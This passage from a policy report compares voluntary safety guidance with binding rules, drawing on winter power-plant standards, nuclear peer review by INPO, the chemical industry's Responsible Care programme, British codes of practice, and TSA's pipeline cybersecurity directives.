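An owner who cannot protect a unit may declare a constraint. The first version of EOP-012 let owners cite technical, commercial or operational reasons. One provision required enough protection for a unit to run for at least twelve hours at its design temperature, but an owner could instead explain why this was impossible. FERC objected that owners might use such declarations to opt out of the standard, and told NERC to prevent this.

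NERC's second version still referred to "reasonable cost". In June 2024 FERC told NERC to remove all mention of cost and to write objective, detailed criteria. Under the third version, an owner can still declare that a measure is impossible, but the body that enforces the standard has to validate each declaration and can now reject it. That body also has to review each declaration every 36 months.

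So far owners have used the exemption mostly for wind and solar power. NERC (2025) found from owners' data that they had declared constraints on about 4 per cent of American winter capacity. Wind and solar units made up 71 per cent of that constrained capacity, and their owners said no commercially viable remedy existed. The likely problems are ice on blades and snow on panels. Owners gave economic reasons for only 42 units, which make up 0.4 per cent of national capacity.

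NERC's filing also states that 99 per cent of capacity could operate at its design temperature, but this figure comes from the owners, whose stated design temperatures were badly wrong in 2021. NERC found cases where an owner had reported a minimum operating temperature above the unit's calculated design temperature, and said it would follow up. It also suspected errors in some southern areas where the calculated temperature was close to freezing. Errors there matter because the standard does not require freeze protection for a unit with a design temperature above 32°F.

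### Inspections in Texas

Texas has its own weatherization rule for power plants and transmission facilities, and it relies less on what owners report. By October 2025, ERCOT had carried out 4,079 inspections over four winters and three summers, including 2,646 at generating plants. ERCOT planned at least 450 more for the winter of 2025–26, according to its *Winter Storm Fern* (2026).

The rule requires owners to list their critical components. In Texas these are the parts whose failure would stop a unit, prevent it from starting or cut its output by more than 5 per cent. Power Magazine describes two transformer failures in February 2025 that show how a plant can follow such a system and still fail. In one, oil ran low in a device that adjusts the transformer's voltage. The plant had not listed the device, and the weather was colder than the device was designed for. An alarm reached an off-site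 control centre, but nobody acted on it before the transformer shut down the next day. In the other, badly calibrated switches gave a false low-oil reading.

ERCOT responded by telling owners to add these parts to their lists, check the sensors and train control-centre staff to act on the alarms. If the guidance had been voluntary, ERCOT could have made the same suggestions but would have had less power to check whether owners followed them.

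In Texas, outages at plants other than wind and solar peaked above 30,000 MW in February 2021, but stayed at around 8,000 to 10,000 MW in the storms of January 2024, January 2025 and February 2025. The weather in these later storms was also much milder. *January 2025 Arctic Events* (FERC and NERC, 2025) reports that Texas weather stations averaged 6.4 consecutive days with a mean temperature at or below freezing in the 2021 storm, 2.6 in January 2024 and 1.7 in late January 2025. A shorter freeze gives pipes and gas wells less time to fail, so the inspections can't account for the whole drop.

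### The storms after 2021

The next national test came in December 2022, before any federal winter standard for plants was in force. Unplanned outages reached 90,500 MW in the eastern grid, and operators ordered power cuts of 5,400 MW in the Southeast. Texas, which already had its own rule, avoided them. This is weak evidence that the rule worked, because temperatures fell faster in the Southeast, by an average of 35°F over twelve hours compared with 28°F in Texas.

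Operators have not ordered any cuts in the major winter storms since. The table sets out the whole series.

| Storm | Winter rules for plants | Area counted | Unplanned outages | Ordered cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | None | Texas and the south-west | 29,700 MW | Yes |
| January 2014 | None | Texas, central and eastern states | 19,500 MW | Yes |
| January 2018 | None | South-central states | 15,800 MW | No |
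| February 2021 | None | Texas and south-central states | 61,305 or 65,622 MW | 23,418 MW |
| December 2022 | Texas only | Part of the eastern grid | 90,500 MW | 5,400 MW |
| January 2024 | Texas rule, federal plan requirement | Several regions | No total published | No |
| January 2025 | Texas rule, second version of EOP-012 | Most of the eastern and Texas grids | 71,022 MW | No |
| January–February 2026 | Texas rule, third version of EOP-012 | Midwest, Northeast and South | Similar to January 2025 | No |

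The outage totals cover different areas, so they do not show a trend. The 2025 total is higher than the 2021 total, but it covers a much larger area, so the increase does not mean plants got worse. The 2025 total was about a fifth lower than the December 2022 total despite covering a larger area, so the real improvement was probably greater than a fifth. Figures also vary for a single storm. FERC and NERC put the 2021 losses at 65,622 MW in their first report and 61,305 MW in the later one.

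Figures from one region are more useful. MISO, whose grid runs from Manitoba to the Gulf Coast, lost roughly 21,000 MW of additional generation in both February 2021 and December 2022, but about 9,000 MW in January 2025. Milder weather is a less convincing explanation for the drop here than in Texas, because the late January 2025 freeze lasted slightly longer than the December 2022 one in the three NERC regions that cover most of MISO's area. But the temperature fell less suddenly, which gave operators and plant staff more time to react.

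Grid operators ordered no power cuts during the storms of early 2026, but the storms were a close call. James Robb, who heads NERC, told a House subcommittee that the January storm was a "near-miss event" (Robb, 2026, *Testimony of James B. Robb*). He said that grid operators had declared 26 energy emergencies. Two were at the highest level, at which cuts may be imminent. The Department of Energy issued 20 emergency orders, some of which made extra generation available. About a million people did lose power, because ice and falling trees brought down local lines.

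In September 2026 FERC announced that its joint review with NERC had found outages in these storms comparable to those of January 2025 and less severe than in earlier storms. The review credited the cold-weather standards, but also lessons from previous storms, early starts by generators, better awareness of grid conditions, and the emergency orders. Howland (2026), in *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms*, also reported that power transfers between regions played a key role.

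### How much the standards explain

Some of the improvement came before EOP-012 took effect. In the January 2024 storm, when only the plan requirement and the Texas rule were in force, generators had fewer outages than in past storms, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities. Owners may have been preparing for the stricter standard they knew was coming, responding to the two disasters they had just been through, or both. These reasons are hard to separate, partly because the federal review of the storm did not publish total outages. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *FERC and NERC Review of Winter Storm Gas Failures Lacks Transparency* criticised the agencies for withholding data on generator failures while claiming that the industry had learned its lessons.

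Grid operators also began to order plants to start earlier. A unit that is already warm and running is less likely to fail than one that has to start in the coldest hour, and an early order gives a gas plant time to buy fuel. Monitoring Analytics' *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) reports that PJM, the grid operator for much of the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, scheduled plants in advance in January 2026, partly because temperatures were below the limits at which some units could start or run. Early scheduling therefore reduced the harm from units that were still vulnerable to cold. PJM had done the same in the storms of 2024 and 2025.

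The gas supply improved too, and binding rules can explain little of the improvement. Power Magazine notes that freeze protection for gas facilities remains voluntary in most of North America. Yet gas production, which collapsed in 2021, fell only slightly in January 2025 and moderately in early 2026. Gas companies and grid operators communicated better before the later storms. A new federal standard requires grid operators to spare critical gas facilities when they order power cuts, but they did not need to order any. The improvement might count as a success for voluntary action, although the Texas gas fields had a much shorter freeze in 2025 than in 2021.

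Gas plants still failed in large numbers in some regions. Goggin (2026) reported in testimony to Congress that 25 per cent of gas-fired capacity in SPP was out of service at peak demand during the January 2026 storm, compared with 12 per cent in PJM and 7 per cent in MISO. These rates include plants that lacked fuel, so they don't measure winterization alone.

Batteries probably explain little of the national improvement. They can help an operator avoid power cuts, but they don't keep sensing lines from freezing. At the hour of highest generation in January 2025, storage supplied about 2,000 MW out of 678,000 MW, or 0.3 per cent. Batteries may have mattered more in Texas, where ERCOT introduced a market design in December 2025 that makes better use of them, although Robb told Congress that solar power and batteries help Texas mainly in summer and are "not very effective" in winter.

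Lower demand also helped in 2026. Both Robb and ERCOT said that school and business closures reduced electricity use and that the weather was warmer than forecast in at least some places. By contrast, ISO New England's *Winter 2025/2026 recap* (2026) reports that temperatures there averaged 15°F for 19 days, 11 degrees below normal, but that the grid stayed reliable. For several days, however, New England's gas plants depended on deliveries of liquefied natural gas.

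The MISO figures allow a rough test of the standards, assuming the causes of failure there were the same as across the whole affected area in 2021, when freezing accounted for 44.2 per cent. If winterization had prevented every freezing failure and changed nothing else, losses would have fallen from 21,000 MW to about 11,700 MW. They actually fell to about 9,000 MW, so something else must have helped, unless winterization also prevented some of the mechanical and electrical failures that cold makes more common. The standards could still account for a large share of the drop, but MISO's surveys of plant owners show cold-weather capability improving steadily from 2021, well before EOP-012 applied.

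NERC's own data are less encouraging. In its 2025 filing, NERC reported that forced outages over the whole winter of 2024–25 were "consistent with historical performance". A whole-winter average can hide better performance on the few coldest days, but this one shows no general improvement in reliability. NERC has an interest in the outcome, since it wrote the standards and enforces them.

The standards therefore probably explain a moderate part of the fall in plant outages, and less of the absence of ordered cuts, which also depends on demand, imports and reserves that a plant owner does not control. The case against relying on advice alone is stronger, because after ten years of it most units had plans, but many failed in weather they were supposed to withstand. Advice is still useful alongside the rule. MRO's *Generation Outages During Extreme Cold Weather*, from NERC's regional body for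 the northern and central plains, recommends the voluntary winter guideline to owners who must now comply with EOP-012.

The Texas rule has not yet been tested in conditions like those that led to it. None of the later storms that FERC and NERC compared, up to January 2025, kept Texas below freezing for even half as long as the 2021 storm.

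## Enforcement by peers, insurers and codes of practice

The voluntary winter guideline for power plants carried no sanction. Some non-binding standards do carry one, because other firms, insurers or courts put pressure on companies that depart from them. The best case for such standards is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which American reactor owners police one another. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme tried something similar with much less pressure, and researchers have compared its members with other firms.

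### The nuclear operators' institute

American utilities created INPO after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. Membership is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs (Camacho 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). The owners had a shared interest in one another's safety because an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the standard study of INPO, takes its title from this idea.

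INPO sends teams to review each plant and monitors performance data between visits. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, an INPO executive, says the data range from the condition of individual components to the number of unplanned events. A company can compare its own reactors with one another and with the rest of the industry. When a team finds a large enough gap, INPO writes it up as an area for improvement. It also rates each plant from 1 (the best) to 5. Executives across the industry learn the ratings, but the public does not.

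The chief executives meet several times a year and must attend the meeting on plant evaluations. The Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) quotes Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, on how this affected him. He said he always knew how the company's two reactors at the Cook plant were doing but knew less about two of its coal-fired units, which could fail without embarrassing him in front of his peers.

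Insurers add financial pressure. Camacho reports that they use INPO's practices as a key reference when deciding whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. A badly run plant may therefore pay higher premiums every year, even if it never has an accident. In the cost model used earlier, the higher premiums act like a penalty that the firm is fairly sure to incur, and advice on rare emergencies usually carries no such penalty. Insurers also have their own money at stake, although only up to the limit of the policy.

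Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. But he also called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", as King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. The NRC can close a reactor, which INPO can't. King and Lenox note that INPO had twice shown its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. An owner who ignored INPO's reviewers therefore had reason to fear a shutdown as well as embarrassment.

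The industry's small size also helped. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* counted 27 members when it was written. Government regulation helped too, because it left utilities with less competition than most firms. A utility that spent heavily on safety was less likely to lose customers to one that didn't.

### How much INPO has achieved

Both INPO and its regulator think highly of INPO's work. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, told Camacho that INPO's reviews were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Camacho also cites a 1998 MIT modelling study, which found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power.

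INPO's effect is hard to separate from everything else that changed after Three Mile Island, including the NRC's own rules. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in an early version of *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, point out that in concentrated industries almost every firm joins a programme at about the same time, so researchers have no outsiders to compare with the members. The absence of another meltdown is weak evidence by itself, because meltdowns would be rare even without INPO.

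INPO's clearest results are also in areas where safety saves owners money. Place puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million. An owner who avoids one every two years saves $5 million a year and can see the saving in the accounts. A precaution that helps only in an accident with a yearly chance of one in 10,000 would have to save the owner $50 billion in that accident to be worth as much on average.

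The plants that had neglected their severe accident guidelines by 2011 all belonged to INPO, so peer pressure had not been enough to keep up the reviews and drills. This may be because reviewers can compare shutdowns and equipment failures across plants every month, but neglected guidelines don't affect those figures until a core starts to melt. INPO is therefore good evidence that peers can improve everyday operation, but weaker evidence that they can prepare firms for a rare emergency.

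### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry had a similar problem with its shared reputation. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls found that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990, and that most people did not distinguish between companies. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, adopted Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

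The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. One code covered emergency response and another process safety. The codes specified practices but set no targets for results. For example, the pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. A board member of the association described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of King and Lenox's study the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

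King and Lenox tested whether members cut their toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies, using the reports that factories must file with the EPA for 1987 to 1996. Their sample had 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members were mostly large, so they owned about a third of the facilities.

The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that level. A firm's score was the average for its facilities, and a firm improved if its score fell from one year to the next. The researchers then compared members with non-members, adjusting for size, past emissions, how well known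 the company was and how much of its business was in chemicals.

Responsible Care members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year. This gap is small, given that yearly changes in the score typically varied by about 0.4 points. In a second test, King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. They therefore concluded only that Responsible Care had not made its members improve faster.

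The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members, but by only about 2 points among members. As one explanation, King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn the attention of campaigners and neighbours to the companies outside it. Membership could then have been what they call a "smoke screen", making good and bad performers look alike. Lenox later attributed the general improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

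### Who chooses to join

A simple comparison like this can mislead because companies chose whether to join. King and Lenox found that firms with higher emissions than expected for their size and sector were more likely to be members. Such firms might have improved slowly whether or not they joined, which would make the programme look worse than it was. If the firms that joined had already been planning to clean up, the programme would look better than it was. The table shows both cases with invented figures for the yearly cut in emissions.

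| Firms that join | Members without the programme | Members with it | Non-members | Apparent effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struggling firms looking for help | 2% | 4% | 5% | −1 point | +2 points |
| Firms already cleaning up | 7% | 7% | 5% | +2 points | None |

King and Lenox's second test deals with part of this problem, but it can detect an effect only from firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also doubt the production figures that King and Lenox used to estimate the size of facilities in earlier years. They found that a plant whose output had fallen by 20 per cent might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

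They tried to solve the selection problem by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant under study. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a factory in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, since it must do some of the work anyway. When Dow joins, all its plants become members, including one in Louisiana that faces no such pressure. If the Louisiana plant's emissions then change compared with those of similar non-member plants, the programme is a likelier cause than the plant's own circumstances. The method fails if cleaning up one plant makes it cheaper to clean up another, for example because the company can reuse the technology.

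The published study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution at all plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so an increase of this size would cancel roughly four years of progress. The size of the effect is uncertain because the early version, which covered fewer plants, found a smaller increase in pollution per employee, and only in some tests. Neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

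### Accidents at member plants

Emissions are a poor measure of readiness for an emergency. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also studied accidents in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, counting 304 between 1988 and 2001 that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Member plants had 1.59 of these accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 at other plants. But the researchers estimated that the Responsible Care programme prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 member plants, a reduction of 69 per cent.

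This is the best statistical evidence that a voluntary programme without outside checks can improve safety, but it is not very strong. The result is significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser standard than the usual 5 per cent. It also implies that, without the programme, member plants would have had 4.31 accidents a year per 100 plants, nearly four times the actual rate at non-member plants. Member plants may have been more dangerous, but a gap that large is hard to believe. When the researchers instead matched member plants with similar non-members, the estimated reduction fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

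Finger and Gamper-Rabindran have a plausible explanation for why accidents might fall while pollution did not. Managers can prevent many accidents by paying more attention to safety, which costs relatively little and reduces the company's insurance and liability bills. Workers want a safe plant too. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment and may save the company nothing. Responsible Care encouraged attention to safety, because chief executives had to sign the yearly reports and faced questions from their counterparts at regional meetings. As with INPO, peer pressure seems to work best on problems that already cost the firm money.

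### Outside certification

King and Lenox had suggested that the programme needed "informed outsiders" to check on members and punish those that fell short. The trade body, by then called the American Chemistry Council, began to change it. Terry Yosie, replying for the programme in the Duke Chronicle in 2002, said a modern management system had replaced the old codes. From 2005, members had to be certified by an outside auditor.

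Two studies tested the change by comparing members' results before and after 2005 with those of non-members over the same years. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same period and found no significant effect on their number or severity.

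The accident result could reflect too little data. The study had 10,315 yearly observations, which would include only about 130 accidents if they were as common as in Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's sample. That is too few to detect a modest improvement. The emissions result is harder to explain this way, because plants report emissions every year.

Certification may have achieved little because it does not require a firm to reach any particular level of safety or pollution. An auditor who certifies a management system confirms that the company has procedures and follows them, which would catch a firm that had adopted the programme only on paper. American power plants had the same problem when many of them froze even though nearly all had winter plans.

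King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective self-regulation programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones are often checked by outsiders. He also cites a government report that credits his research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. INPO fits his description, but the later studies give little sign that certification improved Responsible Care.

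### Evidence from other programmes

Responsible Care is only one programme, so its results may not apply elsewhere. Darnall and Sides (2008), in *Assessing the Performance of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, pooled earlier studies of several programmes and found that participants did not on average improve more than non-participants. A larger analysis, *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (2024), covers 103 studies of 23 programmes and describes the research as inconclusive, partly because most studies looked at a single programme and could not compare programme designs. Pooling helps with that problem but does not remove self-selection from the original studies.

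In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied which firms keep a promise to police themselves. They followed American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep their promises if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Those with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to keep their promises, yet these are the firms a safety programme most needs to change.

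Facilities were also more likely to follow through if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. A firm that volunteers under threat may mainly want the threat to go away, which would make this result consistent with the finding on close surveillance. Reactor owners' behaviour after they settled the severe-accident issue with the NRC in the 1990s fits this explanation. A regulator may therefore get more from steady inspection than from a warning that it drops once firms have signed up.

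### Approved codes of practice

British law can give a code legal weight without making it compulsory. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, can approve a code of practice with a minister's consent. Breaking the code is not itself an offence, but section 17 makes it easier to convict a firm of breaking a legal duty if the firm did not follow the code covering that duty.

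For example, employers have a legal duty to control legionella, a bacterium that can spread through a building's water system and cause fatal pneumonia. The approved code calls for a competent person to take charge of the precautions. Suppose people fall ill at a hotel and prosecutors show that nobody there had this job. If the court considers that part of the code relevant to something the prosecution has to prove, it must treat the point as proved unless the hotel shows that it met the duty in another way. Without the code, the prosecution would first have to show what adequate control required.

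The British firm can use a different method, but it needs good evidence that the method works. An American reactor owner is in a similar position under an NRC regulatory guide. Unlike the reactor owner, the British firm doesn't need to convince anyone in advance, and it may never have to defend its method unless an inspector objects or someone gets hurt.

An approved code is useful only where there is a legal duty behind it. In Britain there nearly always is one, because the 1974 Act requires employers to protect workers and the public so far as is "reasonably practicable". That phrase is as vague as the tsunami sentence in Japan's 2006 guide. The code can add the detail that an inspector needs, and the regulator can revise it without asking Parliament to change the Act. (The European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI also draws its force from legal duties behind it.)

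There is little direct evidence on how much approved codes improve safety. British employers face the general duty, inspections and the code together, so researchers can't easily isolate the code's effect. Approved codes should work best for ordinary hazards, which inspectors and courts see often. For a very rare disaster, prosecution would come too late, so regular inspection against the code would still be necessary.

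### Comply or explain

A "comply or explain" code lets a firm depart from a recommendation if it publicly explains why. The best-known example is Britain's code on how listed companies should run their boards, which grew out of a 1992 committee report. Stock market rules require each company to disclose whether it followed the code and to explain any departure. No official decides whether an explanation is good enough. Shareholders are supposed to do that, and they can vote against the directors or sell their shares.

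Companies have mostly chosen to comply. *Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) covers 245 large non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance rose over the period, but companies that departed from the code often gave standard explanations with little information in them. The rise does not prove that the code worked, since all the companies were subject to it.

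The method would probably be weaker for emergency preparedness, because shareholders have less reason to object. A badly run board can lose them money directly, whereas a chemical plant that skimps on flood protection mainly endangers its neighbours. Shareholders may also not know enough to judge whether an explanation about backup generators makes sense.

The first version of the American cold-weather standard gave power-plant owners a similar option. The body that enforces the standard can now reject their explanations, which makes the explanations a better safeguard because someone competent has to accept them.

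### What the stronger schemes have in common

INPO combines outside checks, ratings that other executives see, and a credible sanction. In the 1990s Responsible Care had none of these beyond some pressure at members' meetings, and its members did not cut pollution faster than non-members. Certification added an outside check in 2005, apparently with little benefit. Outside checks therefore seem to need a worthwhile standard and consequences for failing to meet it. The accident study is a partial exception, and it suggests that firms need less pressure when a precaution saves them money.

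In most of these schemes, the credible sanction comes from government. An early study of Responsible Care, the Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*, suggests that most firms' voluntary compliance may depend on forcing the few free riders to follow the code. A trade body can rarely do this itself. King and Lenox note that competition law often limits the penalties competitors can impose on one another.

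But regulators may relax when an industry appears to police itself. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does voluntary self-regulation provide regulatory relief?*, found that Responsible Care members received fewer planned workplace safety inspections than other firms, and possibly more lenient ones. Inspecting members less would be reasonable if they were safer, but the evidence for that is thin, and their raw accident rate was higher.

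The NRC is now doing something similar with nuclear power. Camacho reports that it is cutting back its oversight at the direction of the White House, and that Nieh has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer plant inspections. The NRC already relies on INPO for parts of its oversight of training, and the two jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). If owners listen to INPO partly because they fear the NRC, fewer inspections could weaken INPO's influence as well as the NRC's.

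Another problem for INPO is that some new reactor companies may not join. In April 2026, only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactor designs belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers, although another, Oklo, hoped to join within the year. It is too early to say that the newcomers have refused, because many have never built a reactor and several are years away from producing electricity. An adviser to one of them, Aalo Atomics, said the company first wanted to know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors.

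The newcomers have some reason to hesitate. Devanney, a critic of INPO, argues that the big utilities control it and have little reason to welcome competitors, and that it ignores cost. He says a plant's dues are about as large as its liability insurance premium. His criticism is one-sided, but a body run by established firms could set standards that suit large conventional reactors. INPO has invited the new companies onto an advisory committee to discuss what they need. It cannot compel them to join INPO, and until they do, its reviewers have no role at their plants.

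## When voluntary guidance becomes law: pipelines and offshore drilling

American regulators made voluntary guidance binding for offshore drilling in 2010 and for pipelines in 2021, each time within months of a disaster and after a decade or more of advice. They could move quickly because they based the rules on existing guidance, but the rules kept some of its weaknesses. Regulators were also slower to check on firms than to issue orders.

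### The pipeline guidelines

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has been responsible for pipeline security since 2001. *Pipeline Cybersecurity* (Parfomak and Jaikaran, 2021), a report for Congress, notes that TSA had the power to regulate but relied on voluntary guidance for most of the next two decades. A 2007 law required TSA to issue regulations if it considered them appropriate, and it issued none. In 2008 the Department of Transportation's inspector general warned that nobody could enforce the guidance unless TSA turned it into a regulation.

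TSA published its Pipeline Security Guidelines in 2011 and revised them in March 2018. The guidelines advised operators to write a security plan, identify critical facilities, assess those facilities' weaknesses at least every 36 months, and protect the computers that control the pipeline. TSA staff also visited companies to compare their practices with the guidelines. Companies could refuse these reviews, but TSA officials said none had.

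The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the programme in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018). All ten pipeline operators it interviewed said they had implemented the parts of the guidelines they considered applicable. Five called the guidelines generally or somewhat effective. One said it did not assess its facilities every 36 months because it lacked the staff. Ten operators can't represent the whole industry, but low adoption was apparently not the main problem.

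TSA ranked the 100 most important pipeline systems by the volume they carried. The main problem was that it let each operator decide which of its facilities were critical, and then inspected mainly those facilities. GAO found that operators of at least 34 of the 100 systems had listed no critical facilities. The true number may have been higher, because TSA's data for another ten systems were missing.

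TSA officials replied that these companies had enough spare capacity to manage without any single facility, and that staff had questioned them closely. Some of the companies were probably right. But TSA's eight criteria for a critical facility were vague enough to allow almost any answer. One criterion was whether an attack could "cause mass casualties or significant health effects". One operator told GAO that this could mean a fixed number of victims or enough to overwhelm the local health department. Another operator wrote its own criteria because TSA's were unclear, and found two more critical facilities. Three of the ten operators suspected that some companies were exploiting the vagueness, since a company that listed nothing avoided inspection.

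TSA also had few people to run the programme. Its pipeline branch had 14 staff in 2013, one in 2014 and six from 2015 to 2018. It carried out no company-level reviews in the 2014 financial year, although it needed 46 reviews to cover the top 100 systems once. By late 2018, it had gone more than five years without tracking whether companies acted on the recommendations from those reviews.

The guidelines also became outdated because TSA had no schedule for updating them. The 2018 revision drew on a cybersecurity framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A month later, the institute published a new version with a section on the risks of buying compromised equipment and software, so TSA's guidelines lacked that material. TSA accepted GAO's criticisms. It began annual reviews of the guidelines in 2019 and published clearer criteria for critical facilities in April 2021.

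### The Colonial Pipeline attack

On 7 May 2021 the Colonial Pipeline Company, which supplies fuel to much of the East Coast, found ransomware on its business computers. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Federal investigators saw no sign that the attackers had reached the computers that control the pipeline, but the company disconnected those computers as a precaution, which stopped the flow of fuel. It restarted the pipeline on 12 May, after drivers in the Southeast had begun to run short of petrol.

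Following the guidelines would probably not have stopped the attack. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Gordon 2021), GAO's testimony to the Senate that July, said the guidelines' cybersecurity section left out several known defences against current threats, including ransomware. Federal security alerts did recommend such defences, including multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Colonial's chief executive told another Senate committee in June that the attackers had got in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password.

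Better preparation might still have limited the damage. In February 2020 federal officials had described a ransomware attack that spread from a gas facility's business network to its control network and shut a pipeline for two days. The operator had not properly separated the two networks. Colonial's managers feared a similar spread. If they had tested the separation between their own networks and trusted it, they might have kept fuel flowing while they repaired the business computers.

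The attack is therefore weak evidence that firms ignore advice and better evidence that the advice was out of date. A binding rule with the same text would have had the same gaps. TSA would have needed to update the rule and check that operators followed the changes.

### Directives in place of advice

TSA can issue a security directive without public consultation if it decides that transport security requires immediate action. Its first pipeline directive took effect on 28 May 2021, three weeks after the attack. Operators of critical pipelines had to report cyber incidents within 12 hours and appoint a cybersecurity coordinator. They also had to compare their practices with the voluntary guidelines and report any gaps within 30 days. Parfomak and Jaikaran cite TSA's statement that every company covered by the directive filed this report. In 2018, GAO could learn how closely companies followed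 the guidelines only by asking a few of them.

The second directive took effect on 26 July. It required specific protections against ransomware, a recovery plan, and a yearly review of each company's computer network design. A law firm's account on JD Supra puts the maximum fine at $11,904 a day for each violation, or about $4.3 million a year. In the earlier cost model, the unprepared firm saved a net $1.5 million a year. A $4.3 million fine would wipe out that saving if the firm put its chance of paying it at about 35 per cent.

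Companies complained that the second directive was too prescriptive and that TSA had not consulted them properly. Senator Marsha Blackburn said some might have to upgrade thousands of pieces of equipment, even though shortages meant they could not buy replacements. In 2022 TSA rewrote the directive. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *TSA Updates Cybersecurity Requirements for "Critical" Pipelines and LNG Facilities* (2023), the new version set outcomes that companies had to achieve and let each propose how to achieve them.

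A further revision in July 2023 added regular testing. Pipeline & Gas Journal's *TSA Updates Cybersecurity Requirements for Pipeline Owners, Operators* lists the main changes, and the security company Dragos (2023) adds that TSA can overrule an operator's list of critical computer systems. The table compares the revised requirements with the voluntary guidelines.

| Subject | Voluntary guidelines, 2018 | Directives after the 2023 revision |
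|---|---|---|
| What counts as critical | The operator decides which facilities to list | TSA can make the operator add computer systems to its list |
| Checks on security measures | Operators assess critical facilities every 36 months, if they choose | Operators must assess all their cybersecurity measures every three years and report results annually |
| Approval | None | TSA reviews and approves the yearly assessment plan |
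| Practice | No required exercise | Yearly exercise that tests at least two goals of the response plan and includes staff named in it |

These changes address most of what GAO had criticised, but TSA was slow to ensure that companies complied. DHS OIG (2023), the inspector general of TSA's parent department, found that the directives should strengthen pipeline security if operators implement them, but that TSA had not ensured they all did so on time. The news site HSToday reports that several critical operators had missed at least one requirement of the second directive. TSA had sent warning notices and agreed action plans with operators, but it could not easily tell which requirements remained unmet because it had no formal system for tracking them. GAO had found much the same problem in 2018, when the programme was voluntary.

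Nobody outside the government can easily tell whether pipelines have become harder to attack. TSA keeps companies' reports under the directives confidential for security reasons, and companies may not disclose attacks publicly. The directives have produced more reports, plans and exercises, but there is little public evidence about how companies would perform in another attack.

### The unfinished rule

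Each directive expires after a year unless TSA renews it. DHS's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2024) records that TSA extended the first one for another year in May 2023. TSA meant to replace the directives with a permanent regulation, but kept missing its target dates. *TSA updates security directive for pipeline operators with requirements for testing plans* (Mitchell, 2023) reported in July 2023 that TSA would probably propose the regulation that autumn. The inspector general's audit gave mid-2024 as the target for the final version. TSA did not publish its proposal until November 2024, and there was no public sign of a final rule by early October 2026.

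Yearly renewal lets TSA revise the requirements as threats change, but companies can't be sure that a requirement will outlast the equipment they buy to meet it.

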